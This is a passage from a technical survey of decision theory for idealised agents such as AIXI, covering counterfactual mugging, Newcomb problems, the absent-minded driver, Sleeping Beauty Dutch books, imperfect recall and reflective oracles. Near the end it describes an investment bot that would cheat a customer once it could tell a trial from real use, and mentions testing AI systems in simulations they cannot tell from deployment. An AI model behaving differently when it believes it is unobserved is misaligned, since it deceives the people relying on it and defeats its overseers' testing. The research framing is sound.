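AIXI also takes both boxes when they are transparent. Unlike in the opaque version, it sees the contents before it chooses, so the probability of a full box is the same for both policies, and taking the extra \$1,000 can only increase its payoff.

Repetition can change AIXI's answer. LessWrong Wiki reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that if the mugging recurs, one should pay to improve the chance of receiving \$10,000 in the next round. AIXI can represent the hypothesis that the mugger pays on heads only if the agent paid the last time it was asked. Under this hypothesis, paying \$100 now adds \$5,000 to the expected reward from the next toss. Considering only that toss, AIXI would pay if it gave the hypothesis a probability above 2% and if, under its other hypotheses, the mugger's payment didn't depend on AIXI's answer. Nesov rules out this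 reason to pay by making the offer unique.

An agent can also process its observations one at a time without dropping the branches they exclude. The infra-Bayesian agent built by Aryal and colleagues, which judges policies by their worst case over a set of hypotheses, stores each hypothesis as a scaled probability distribution $\lambda\mu$ and an offset $b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the raw update is

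$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1 - L)\,g)\big).$$

In this formula, $L$ is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and $g$ gives the return of each complete history. The distribution keeps only the branches that are still possible, and the expected return of the others goes into the offset. In the mugging, observing tails adds \$5,000 to the offset if the policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse. The payment subtracts \$50, so the totals are still \$4,950 and 0.

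The agent must compare these totals before it rescales each hypothesis separately. Aryal and colleagues normalize after the raw update. When there is only one ordinary probability distribution, normalizing removes the offset and leaves Bayes' rule, under which the agent refuses.

### Paying not to know

In an action-dependent environment, free information never lowers the expected reward of an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. But when a predictor reads the policy, an updating agent may do better without the information.

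Suppose Omega offers to ask the agent for a decision before revealing how the coin landed, and then to carry out that decision. An agent that doesn't yet know the result accepts the deal, which is worth \$4,950 to it. If it learns the result first, it will refuse on tails, Omega will know this, and the game will be worth nothing. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to \$4,950 for Omega to withhold the result until the agent has decided.

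Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an evidential agent, which would pay for a blindfold when facing the transparent boxes. If the predictor forecasts the blindfolded choice with 99% accuracy, the agent faces the opaque version, where it takes one box and expects \$990,000. If it can see, it expects \$11,000, so the blindfold is worth up to \$979,000. A causal agent would gain nothing from a blindfold, because it takes both boxes in the opaque version too.

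An updateless agent gains nothing from the blindfold, because its policy can prescribe the same action whatever it sees and so achieve any result it could get blindfolded. This assumes that the predictor responds only to the policy. If somebody rewards agents for not having looked, an updateless agent will also do worse by looking.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant gives an example where an agent knows something the predictor does not. The agent sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then takes either 5 or 10. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken 5 after seeing a 0.

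An agent that updates on the bit always takes 10. When it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, and when it sees a 0, the prediction doesn't increase its reward. Taking 10 on seeing a 1 and 5 on seeing a 0 gives up 2.5 on average but gains half of the large reward, so this policy is better if the large reward is greater than 5.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common and gives secrets and poker as examples. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have a secret. In poker, if a player bets only with strong hands, opponents will fold whenever the player bets. Bluffing with weak hands helps the player win more with strong ones.

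### Should the agent pay after tails?

Both sides agree that paying is worth \$4,950 before the coin toss and costs \$100 after tails. They disagree about which number the agent should act on once it knows the result.

Supporters of paying often appeal to precommitment. Nesov notes that an agent warned about the game could sign a contract that fined it \$1,000 for refusing Omega. Yudkowsky and Soares use the transparent boxes to argue more generally that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act predictably as if one were bound. Acting this way also saves the cost of the contract and works when the agent gets no warning.

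One reply is that a contract changes the payoffs. With the fine, refusing costs \$1,000 and paying costs \$100. Without it, refusing costs nothing. Someone can therefore consistently hold that the agent should have signed but, since it didn't, should refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice if, by its own standard, agents should stop using it as soon as possible.

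Abram Demski questions in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* whether updateless decision theory itself passes that test. Nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its decision theory if it could rewrite its own program. Demski expects that an agent that started with a very broad prior would probably rewrite itself because of its ignorance. So the self-endorsement argument counts against updating but does not establish updateless decision theory.

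Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on results, noting that agents that follow the advance ranking end up richer on average. Causal decision theorists have traditionally answered that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They point out that a predictor could reward only agents who choose the alphabetically first option, and that this would not make choosing alphabetically rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted action, so an agent using any method can qualify by predictably taking that action.

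But the average includes both outcomes of the coin flip. Among agents who have seen tails, those who refuse are \$100 richer than those who pay. LessWrong notes that the community's slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could therefore be read as advice to refuse. One can count the payers as winners only after deciding to include the heads outcome, which did not happen.

A symmetric version of the game avoids this difficulty. Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays \$10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gets \$9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. But the \$10,000 depends on what the agent would have done on the other side, so an agent that considers only the consequences on the actual side refuses. The policy ranked best in advance earns more whichever way the coin lands, so there is no need to average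 over the two outcomes.

This shows that an agent that ignores other branches can do worse in every branch, but it does not settle Nesov's original case, where the agent pays in only one branch. An updating agent might also pay in the symmetric game if it is sure that it will make the same choice on both sides, because it could then treat its payment as evidence that it would have paid on the other side too.

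How well an updateless agent does also depends on the other agents it meets. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai considers a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, with no way to tell them apart. Pairs of agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The causal agents do better because they defect against partners who mostly cooperate. Dai leaves open what this implies, but at least an agent in that population could not use average earnings to argue for becoming updateless.

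The case for refusing rests largely on dominance. One action dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world fixed. After tails, refusing leaves the agent \$100 richer whatever Omega would have done on heads. Taking both transparent boxes likewise adds \$1,000 whatever the predictor has done. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so we should not hold the prediction fixed while varying that output.

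This reply is more persuasive for the boxes than for the mugging. An agent that leaves \$1,000 behind gets \$1,000,000, and only because it is the kind of agent that leaves the \$1,000. An agent that pays Omega after tails gets nothing back, so to justify paying, it has to care how well its policy does across branches, including one it knows is not actual.

A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make this concern seem ordinary with an example in which your neighbour Bob buys you a \$100 lottery ticket while you are out. Only two tickets are left, and one of them will win \$10,000. Bob picks the losing ticket and asks for the \$100 back. Many people would pay him, even though they could no longer win. Other commenters replied that people have reasons to treat Bob well that don't apply to Omega, such as friendship and the hope of similar favours later. It is also unclear whether Bob would have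 withheld the winnings from someone who would not have repaid a loss.

Some agents could pay without giving up updating. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a causal agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks it may be a simulation run by the predictor. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, one-boxing has an expected advantage of \$499,500, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box.

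The same reasoning works for the mugging if Omega makes its prediction on heads by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" could then be the simulation, and if it considers that as likely as being the real agent, paying is again worth \$4,950. The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. It also requires a way to assign probabilities to being the real agent or a simulation, which is harder when the number of simulations varies.

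Opponents of paying can also ask which earlier standpoint should count. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from, since the agent's probability of heads was one half before it heard the result and is now zero. Demski adds that the problem statement already includes the tails result, so we have to construct the even prior ourselves before applying updateless decision theory. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so someone who knew enough about the toss in advance would have expected tails and never planned to pay.

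Timing can also matter in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any time after its birth will plan to take both boxes, because only a plan made from an earlier standpoint could influence the forecast. An account of what the agent would have wanted in advance therefore needs to specify how far in advance and with what information.

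For an agent like AIXI, the natural choice of prior is the universal mixture it starts with, before its first percept. However, this does not explain why the agent should still base its choices on that prior after it has seen evidence.

Demski's post presents that question as a dialogue. A defender of updatelessness argues that an agent must trust its prior, which is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski answers that people can trust beliefs they don't yet have. Alice may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, and she may expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones. The defender replies that an agent whose prior includes trust in its later beliefs will use those beliefs when they arrive, so it never needs to replace the prior. Demski doubts that a prior can always include this trust, since it would have to contain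 all the detailed beliefs the agent might later form.

Demski then imagines designing an updateless AI meant to use the human prior. The designers have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the AI can later work out which is correct. If it stayed updateless about this, it would keep compromising between the two, which could be disastrous by the standards of the correct one. Even the defender agrees that the AI should update here. Demski concludes that agents should sometimes update and sometimes not, but has no precise rule for when. A fair coin is a plausible case for keeping the prior, because learning that it landed tails gives the agent no reason to think even odds were a mistake.

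## What changes when the environment contains copies of the agent?

An environment can depend on the agent's policy even if nothing in it makes predictions. Running the agent's program in two places is enough. If both copies have the same information, a single entry in the policy determines what they both do.

Forgetting has the same effect, because someone who can't remember whether they have already made a decision must follow the same rule both times. Game theorists therefore study copies as a form of imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples that involve no forgetting: a program that many users run at once, and an agent that someone simulates before trusting it in the real world.

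*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) gives the standard definitions. An agent has perfect recall if any two situations it can't tell apart come after the same sequence of its own information and actions. It is absentminded if it can be in the same state of information twice in one run. Perfect recall rules out absentmindedness. AIXI has perfect recall because its information at each step is the whole history so far, which grows with every step. The proof that updateless and updating choices agree changes the policy from one history onwards and leaves every other decision in place, and this step relies on perfect recall.

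### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is on a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at the second the driver won't remember having passed the first.

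A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Randomising does better. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each junction, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following work by John Isbell in 1957, that randomising at the decision points can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent is absentminded.

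Suppose the driver adopts this plan and reaches a junction. Every trip passes the first junction and two thirds of trips reach the second, so three in five visits to a junction are visits to the first. The driver now reconsiders and looks for a new probability $q$ of continuing, to apply here and at any later junction. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q),$$

which is highest at $q = 1/3$. The driver wants to abandon the plan despite having learned nothing, since it was certain from the start that a junction would come. The only plan that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and it is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19.

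The calculation counts some consequences twice. A trip that passes both junctions appears once under "I am at the first" and again under "I am at the second", and both times the new $q$ changes what happens at the second junction. This makes exiting look better than it is.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider a different review, in which the driver chooses only for the present junction and assumes that the original plan applies at the other. Weight each junction by its expected number of visits, 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. The two actions then score

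$$\text{exit: } \; 1 \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 4 = \tfrac{8}{3},$$
$$\text{continue: } \; 1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{8}{3}.$$

The actions tie, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. (Dividing by the 5/3 expected visits turns each score into an expected payoff of 8/5.)

Others disputed that there was ever a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that this creates no inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* rejects the set-up, arguing that a properly formulated problem never puts two decision points on the same path into one state of information. There were enough replies for Piccione and Rubinstein to classify them in a second paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*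 (1997). In their original paper, they say that committing to the best advance plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a general version of the tie. In Taylor's environments, the agent receives an observation in each state and acts on it without remembering earlier ones. Its action determines the probabilities of the next state, and the run ends at a terminal state with some utility. The absent-minded driver fits this description. Newcomb's problem also fits if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy's decision can be one of the states.

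For a policy $\pi$, let $F^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, for every observation $o$, each action it sometimes takes has the highest value of

$$\sum_{s \text{ shows } o} F^{\pi}(s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This reasoning is causal because the agent imagines changing one act while holding its other acts fixed. The visit counts are weights that represent its uncertainty about where it is. Philosophers call this weighting the self-indication assumption (SIA), hence "CDT+SIA" in the title.

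The theorem states that every policy that is best in advance is also locally optimal. To see why, take a policy that sometimes chooses action $b$ on seeing $o$, and move a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from $b$ to $a$. The change can take effect at any visit to a state that shows $o$. The chance that it takes effect twice in one run is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible, so the policy's value changes by approximately

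$$\varepsilon \sum_{s \text{ shows } o} F^{\pi}(s)\, \big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,b)\big).$$

If $a$ had a higher local score than $b$, this would be positive and the small shift would improve the policy. No such shift can improve the best policy, so it passes the local test.

The driver's scores of 8/3 are slopes of the advance value, $4cx + c^2$, where $c$ is the probability of continuing and $x$ is the probability of exiting. The slope is $4x + 2c$ as $c$ grows and $4c$ as $x$ grows, and both equal 8/3 at the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues state the general identity that the slope of the advance value in the direction of an action equals the expected number of visits times the action's causal expected utility. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that optimal strategies pass a test of this kind.

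When the environment contains copies of the agent, half of AIXI's equivalence still holds, because an agent that updates and uses the right weights has no reason to deviate from the policy that was best in advance.

### Stable but not best

However, a locally optimal policy may not be the best policy. Suppose two copies of an agent see the same thing, and each must choose X or Y. They earn 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing X is best. But if the policy is to choose Y, a copy that considers switching on its own expects 0 instead of 1, so it stays with Y. Both policies are locally optimal, though always choosing X earns twice as much.

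A third policy also passes the local test. If each copy chooses X with probability 1/3, then X is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ to a single copy and Y is worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so neither copy gains by changing. But the advance value of choosing X with probability $q$ is $2q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 1/3$, so the test accepts the worst policy as well as the best.

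The copies learn nothing that the agent didn't know in advance, so nothing here depends on evidence. The updateless agent does better because it compares whole policies, while a copy that reasons causally compares its options against a policy it takes as given. Taking a policy as given did no harm in backward induction, because AIXI's earlier choices are already in its history when it makes later ones, but two copies that act on the same entry don't choose in any such order.

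*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) uses a related weakness against causal reasoners with visit-count weights. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. Korzukhin argues that the problem arises because causal decision theory lets an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible. The copies above do this when they choose Y to avoid a mismatch, which two identical deterministic copies cannot produce.

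### Evidential reasoning needs different weights

A copy that reasons evidentially treats its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, so it compares 2 with 1 and chooses X. The driver who applied a new $q$ to both junctions also assumed that the choices would match, but went wrong by combining this assumption with visit counts. Evidential reasoning therefore needs a different way to weight the places where the agent might be.

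The Sleeping Beauty problem is about how to choose the weights. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of the first awakening. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake up however the coin landed.

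Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, recounts a test case from Christopher Hitchcock. At each awakening, a bookie offers Beauty a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. Always buying it gains 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails, so in advance it is worth −5. Beauty can score the ticket in four ways:

| Reasoning | Probability of heads | Assumed loss on tails | Score |
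|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, halfer | 1/2 | 10 | 0 |
| Causal, thirder | 1/3 | 10 | −3.33 |
| Evidential, halfer | 1/2 | 20 | −5 |
| Evidential, thirder | 1/3 | 20 | −10 |

The causal halfer ignores the second purchase on tails and will buy the ticket if the bookie makes it slightly cheaper. If she has also taken a Sunday bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails, she loses about 5 whichever way the coin lands. The evidential thirder counts the second purchase twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes. The evidential halfer and the causal thirder count it once. The evidential halfer's score equals the advance value, and the causal thirder's is that value divided by 1.5, the expected number of awakenings. According to Conitzer, Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that these two combinations are safe from Dutch books, implicitly assuming that Beauty has the same information every time she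 wakes.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld gives the parallel theorem for evidential reasoning. On seeing $o$, the agent divides the probability of each complete run containing $o$ equally among the places in that run where it sees $o$, and assumes that its choice applies at all of them. If a run contains three such places, each receives a third of the run's probability, but the sum over places counts the run's utility three times, so the factor of three cancels. The result is the expected utility over the runs that contain $o$, divided by the probability that $o$ occurs at least once.

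The agent's response to $o$ can't affect whether it ever sees $o$. Runs without $o$ therefore add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent ranks its responses to $o$ as it would have in advance. This is the splitting argument for AIXI, with "$o$ occurs at least once" in place of "the run passes through $h$". An absent-minded driver who reasons this way gets the formula $4p - 3p^2$ again and continues with probability 2/3.

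The guarantee covers one observation at a time. Suppose one of the two copies is in a red room and the other in a blue room. Choosing Y in both rooms is again a stable policy, because changing only the choice for the red room would make the two copies choose differently. In the hierarchy that Tewolde and colleagues set out, every policy that is best in advance is stable for an evidential halfer, and every policy that is stable for an evidential halfer is stable for a causal thirder, but neither converse holds.

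### Conitzer's coloured rooms

The copy in the red room might reason that the copy in the blue room faces the same problem with the colours swapped, and will surely choose the same way. This would lead it to X. Conitzer's Dutch book exploits agents that reason this way.

Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without memory of the earlier awakening. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookie sells her two kinds of bet:

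- Before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin shows "grey".
- At each awakening in a white or black room, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin shows "opposite".

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 in all cases. On "grey" she pays 44 and receives 42, and on "opposite" she pays 68 and receives 66.

The first bet is favourable by itself. Suppose that Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three situations are equally likely, and the second coin shows "opposite" in two of them. A causal reasoner expects a payout of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 33 = 22$ for a price of 24 and declines. An evidential reasoner assumes that she also accepts in the black room, if there is one, for a total gain of 18 on "opposite" and a loss of 24 on "grey". The bet then seems to be worth

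$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 24 = 4,$$

and she accepts. In advance, always accepting the second bet is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 18 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 24 = -3$.

Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. When Beauty sees white, she rules out the run in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the only run in which accepting in a black room loses money. She still treats her choice as governing the black room, so she ignores a loss that her choice can cause. The same mismatch arises in counterfactual mugging. Halfers and thirders are equally vulnerable to Conitzer's bets because both accept the probabilities of 1/3.

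Oesterheld acknowledges that the evidential theorem fails once choices at different observations are linked. To repair it, he proposes that an agent should consider that it might be any object perfectly correlated with it. Beauty would then not use the colour to rule out the black-then-grey run. As a halfer, she would keep "grey" and "opposite" at 1/2 each, calculate an expected value of −3, and decline. But this comes close to no longer updating on the colour.

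### Inexact copies

Real predictors and similar agents are rarely exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the causal result extends to things that merely depend on the agent's policy. They model a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy as one that tosses a coin to choose between two methods. It either decides at random whether to fill the box, or simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulated choice. The agent can therefore expect to make one real decision and, on average, half a simulated one. Weighted by these expected counts, one-boxing gains $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1{,}000{,}000$ dollars in the simulation and loses \$1,000 in reality, for a net gain of \$499,000. This equals the difference between the policies' values calculated in advance, which are \$750,000 for one-boxing and \$251,000 for two-boxing.

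Modeling a more complicated dependence requires more simulations. In another of their examples, an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ has a twin that cooperates with probability $\tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$. The agent can think of the twin as running three simulations of the agent, then doing what the majority does with probability $\tfrac{5}{6}$ and the opposite with probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$. For any continuous dependence, they construct a series of simulation models whose best policies approach the best policies of the real problem.

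Continuity matters because simulations only sample the agent's actions. If a predictor fills the box only when the agent is at least 90% likely to one-box, its response jumps at 90%, and no fixed number of samples can show for certain whether a policy meets that threshold. Cooper and colleagues show that in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of self-location reconciles causal reasoning with the best advance policy.

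### The price of forgetting

Under perfect recall, updating step by step is an efficient way to find the policy that is best in advance, but this method no longer works when the environment contains copies of the agent. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given advance value is NP-hard, even with a single state of information and a decision tree three levels deep, whereas under perfect recall an algorithm can find a best policy in polynomial time. A locally stable policy is probably easier to find, because gradient ascent on the advance value leads towards one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to games with several players.

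Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested this on 61 problems. Some model the testing of AI systems in simulations that the systems must not be able to distinguish from deployment. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. The researchers therefore searched for causally stable policies and found that regret matching, a method used in poker programs, reached them faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. The policies it found were worth at least as much as those from gradient descent, but they were not guaranteed to be the best.

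*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures how much an agent would gain by remembering. A driver with perfect recall would continue once and then exit, for a payoff of 4, three times what the forgetful driver can expect. In games with other players, remembering can make an agent worse off. In one of the paper's examples, an investment bot can cheat a customer either during a free trial, when there is little to take, or afterwards, when it holds her money. If the bot can't tell which stage it is in, cheating will probably expose it during the trial, so it stays honest and she invests. If it can tell, it will cheat after the trial. The customer foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off.

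### A second AIXI

Perfect recall prevents AIXI from meeting the same history twice in one run, but a second AIXI can still run elsewhere. If the two agents always receive the same percepts, the second one causes no problem. They share a prior and a tie-breaking rule, so they always act alike, and each percept depends only on the history and the latest action. In the game with X and Y, a reward of 2 follows X and a reward of 1 follows Y. A short program describes this environment, and AIXI can learn to choose X.

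Suppose instead that one agent sees red and the other sees blue. The first agent's reward now depends on what AIXI would do at a history the first agent isn't in. To describe this world correctly, a hypothesis would have to compute AIXI's choice at that history, which no program can do in general.

The reason is that AIXI plans with a mixture $\xi$ that no program can compute. To see why, let each percept be a single bit, and suppose that some program could compute $\xi$. Another program could then call it before every step and output whichever bit is less likely under $\xi$. This second program would be a computable environment, so the mixture would include it with some weight $w > 0$. Since the program is deterministic, its output would have a probability of at least $w$ under $\xi$, however long the output became. But each bit would have a probability of at most one half, so the first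 $n$ bits together would have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If $w = 2^{-100}$, for example, these bounds contradict each other at the 101st bit.

It doesn't help to allow environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The program can't determine how much probability is still missing, so it can't always compute which of two actions has the higher value. There are trivial exceptions, such as Leike and Hutter's mixture in which all actions tie and a fixed rule picks one.

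AIXI can therefore represent its twin only by stand-ins, such as an agent that follows some computable rule or one that mirrors AIXI's latest action. A stand-in may fit the percepts for a long time without being the true explanation. Adding worlds that contain AIXI to the mixture would change the agent that plans with it, and the new mixture could again lack copies of the new agent. A class of hypotheses that includes its own optimal agent has to be designed for that purpose. Researchers have done this with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

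## Can AIXI be extended to environments that read its policy?

AIXI would need two changes to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Its hypotheses would have to include worlds whose percepts depend on what it would do at other histories, and it would have to account for those effects when choosing actions. The UDT-AIXI proposal attempts both changes, but it has problems that block the proofs it needs. Other proposals change the hypotheses or the update, and more theorems have been proved about them, but most of these agents would still refuse to pay.

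### Programs that call the policy

In UDT-AIXI, an environment is a program that receives the observations so far and can call the agent's policy as a subroutine. It can give the policy any string of observations, including one that never occurred, and use the resulting action however it likes. The agent ranks whole policies by their expected reward under the prior:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V(\nu, \pi).$$

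Here $V(\nu, \pi)$ is the expected total reward when the agent follows $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ calls the same $\pi$. The policy takes only observations as input, so any memory the agent has of its own actions must also be an observation. This allows for agents that don't know what they just did and agents that see what they did in a hypothetical situation.

Counterfactual mugging is a short program in this class. The program tosses a coin. After tails, it gives the agent the input "tails, please pay \$100". After heads, it calls the policy on that same input and gives the agent \$10,000 if the policy returns "pay". If the program has prior weight $w$ and no other environment responds to what the agent does on that input, a policy of paying scores $4{,}950w$ more than refusing, so the agent pays.

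However, a best policy may not exist, even with finite sets of actions and observations. Suppose an environment goes through all observation strings in a fixed order until it finds one at which the policy would take a certain action. If that is the $n$th string, the reward is $1 - 1/n$. A policy can always get more reward by first taking the action at a later string, but if it never takes the action, the search runs forever and the policy gets no reward.

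When a best policy exists, finding it is a coordination problem. We can model this as an infinite game with one player for every observation string. Each player picks the action for its string, and all players receive the same payoff, the expected reward of the resulting policy. The best deterministic policy is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can raise the payoff by switching alone. Worse policies can also be equilibria, such as choosing Y in the earlier game with two copies.

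Some of these games are much harder than that one. Omega could imagine many versions of the agent, each with a different observation string, and have each set one true-or-false variable in a logic puzzle. The reward is the number of clauses their joint answer satisfies. Some strings might be very short and others very long, so the agent can't set the variables in any natural order over its lifetime.

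Treating the problem as an ordinary game also fails if the policy randomises. Suppose an environment calls the policy twice on the same input and pays 1 if the two actions match. In ordinary game theory, a player who is indifferent between two actions loses nothing by tossing a coin. Here, an agent that chooses one action with probability $x$ has an expected payoff of $x^2 + (1-x)^2$, because each call samples its action independently. Tossing a fair coin therefore earns 0.5 on average, while always taking the same action earns 1.

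To match the game, the agent would have to toss all its coins once, at the start, and use the resulting deterministic policy for every call. That would be easy if the agent never needed to randomise, but the device that lets environments run agents as powerful as AIXI depends on randomness.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is asked whether a machine $M$, given input $h$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the answer may be random.

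*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains the need for that exception with a machine that contradicts its oracle. The machine queries its oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer is therefore wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering at random with even odds, which makes the machine's probability of outputting 1 exactly one half.

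When a machine never outputs anything on some input, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1 in an arbitrary but consistent way. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that one of them is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce guesses for each answer that eventually converge, but it can't determine when they have converged.

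The randomness causes trouble for UDT-AIXI. Recording the policy's answers and reusing them whenever the environment repeats a call is not known to fix this in general. An environment might never finish its calculation, so the agent gets its next percept by querying the oracle about the environment instead of running it, which loses the record. The oracle can recover a record that fits within a computable limit on its length, but not the record of an environment that may run forever and make infinitely many calls. There is no known way to guarantee that such an environment's later turns agree with its earlier ones.

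A different oracle might avoid this by drawing one complete answer sheet at random, with a 0 or 1 for every machine, and using it for every call. The distribution over sheets would have to be consistent, meaning that the probability that a sheet lists 0 for a machine must equal the probability that the machine outputs 0 when it uses a sheet drawn from the same distribution.

The usual way to prove that such a distribution exists is to use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of candidates to be compact (roughly, every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate in the set). The attempted proof didn't establish this for distributions over infinitely many machines, and an earlier argument for the same kind of oracle didn't check it. The argument works with finitely many players and moves. The oracle's existence remains unproven in the universal case,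 but this doesn't mean that it can't exist.

### AIXI in its own hypothesis class

Reflective oracles do solve the problem for which their inventors designed them. Ordinary AIXI can't consider worlds that contain AIXI. Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's computable environments with machines that may consult a reflective oracle, and it can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. The construction has four steps:

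1. The oracle supplies the probability of each hypothesis's next output bit. A binary search over $p$ finds this probability to any accuracy.
2. An oracle machine can therefore compute a mixture over all the hypotheses, so the mixture is in the class as well.
3. To choose between two actions, the agent uses the oracle to find out which has the higher value. If they tie exactly, it accepts a random choice. The agent is then also an oracle machine.
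4. Running the agent's machine beside an environment's machine gives a third oracle machine, a world that contains the agent. It has positive prior weight.

The contrarian program that computable mixtures could not predict always outputs the bit to which the mixture assigns lower probability. It can also run here, but as the mixture learns to predict it, the consistent answer to its query about which bit is less likely becomes random, and the program's output approaches a series of coin tosses.

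In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the true world positive weight. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* credits Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) with proving that an oracle machine can estimate any of the completed probabilities to within a chosen error, and with solving the grain-of-truth problem for an agent that also predicts its own policy.

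Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, this agent has an algorithm that improves its answers the longer it runs. Nobody has proved as good a result for ordinary AIXI without allowing approximation. They think reflective AIXI's main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation.

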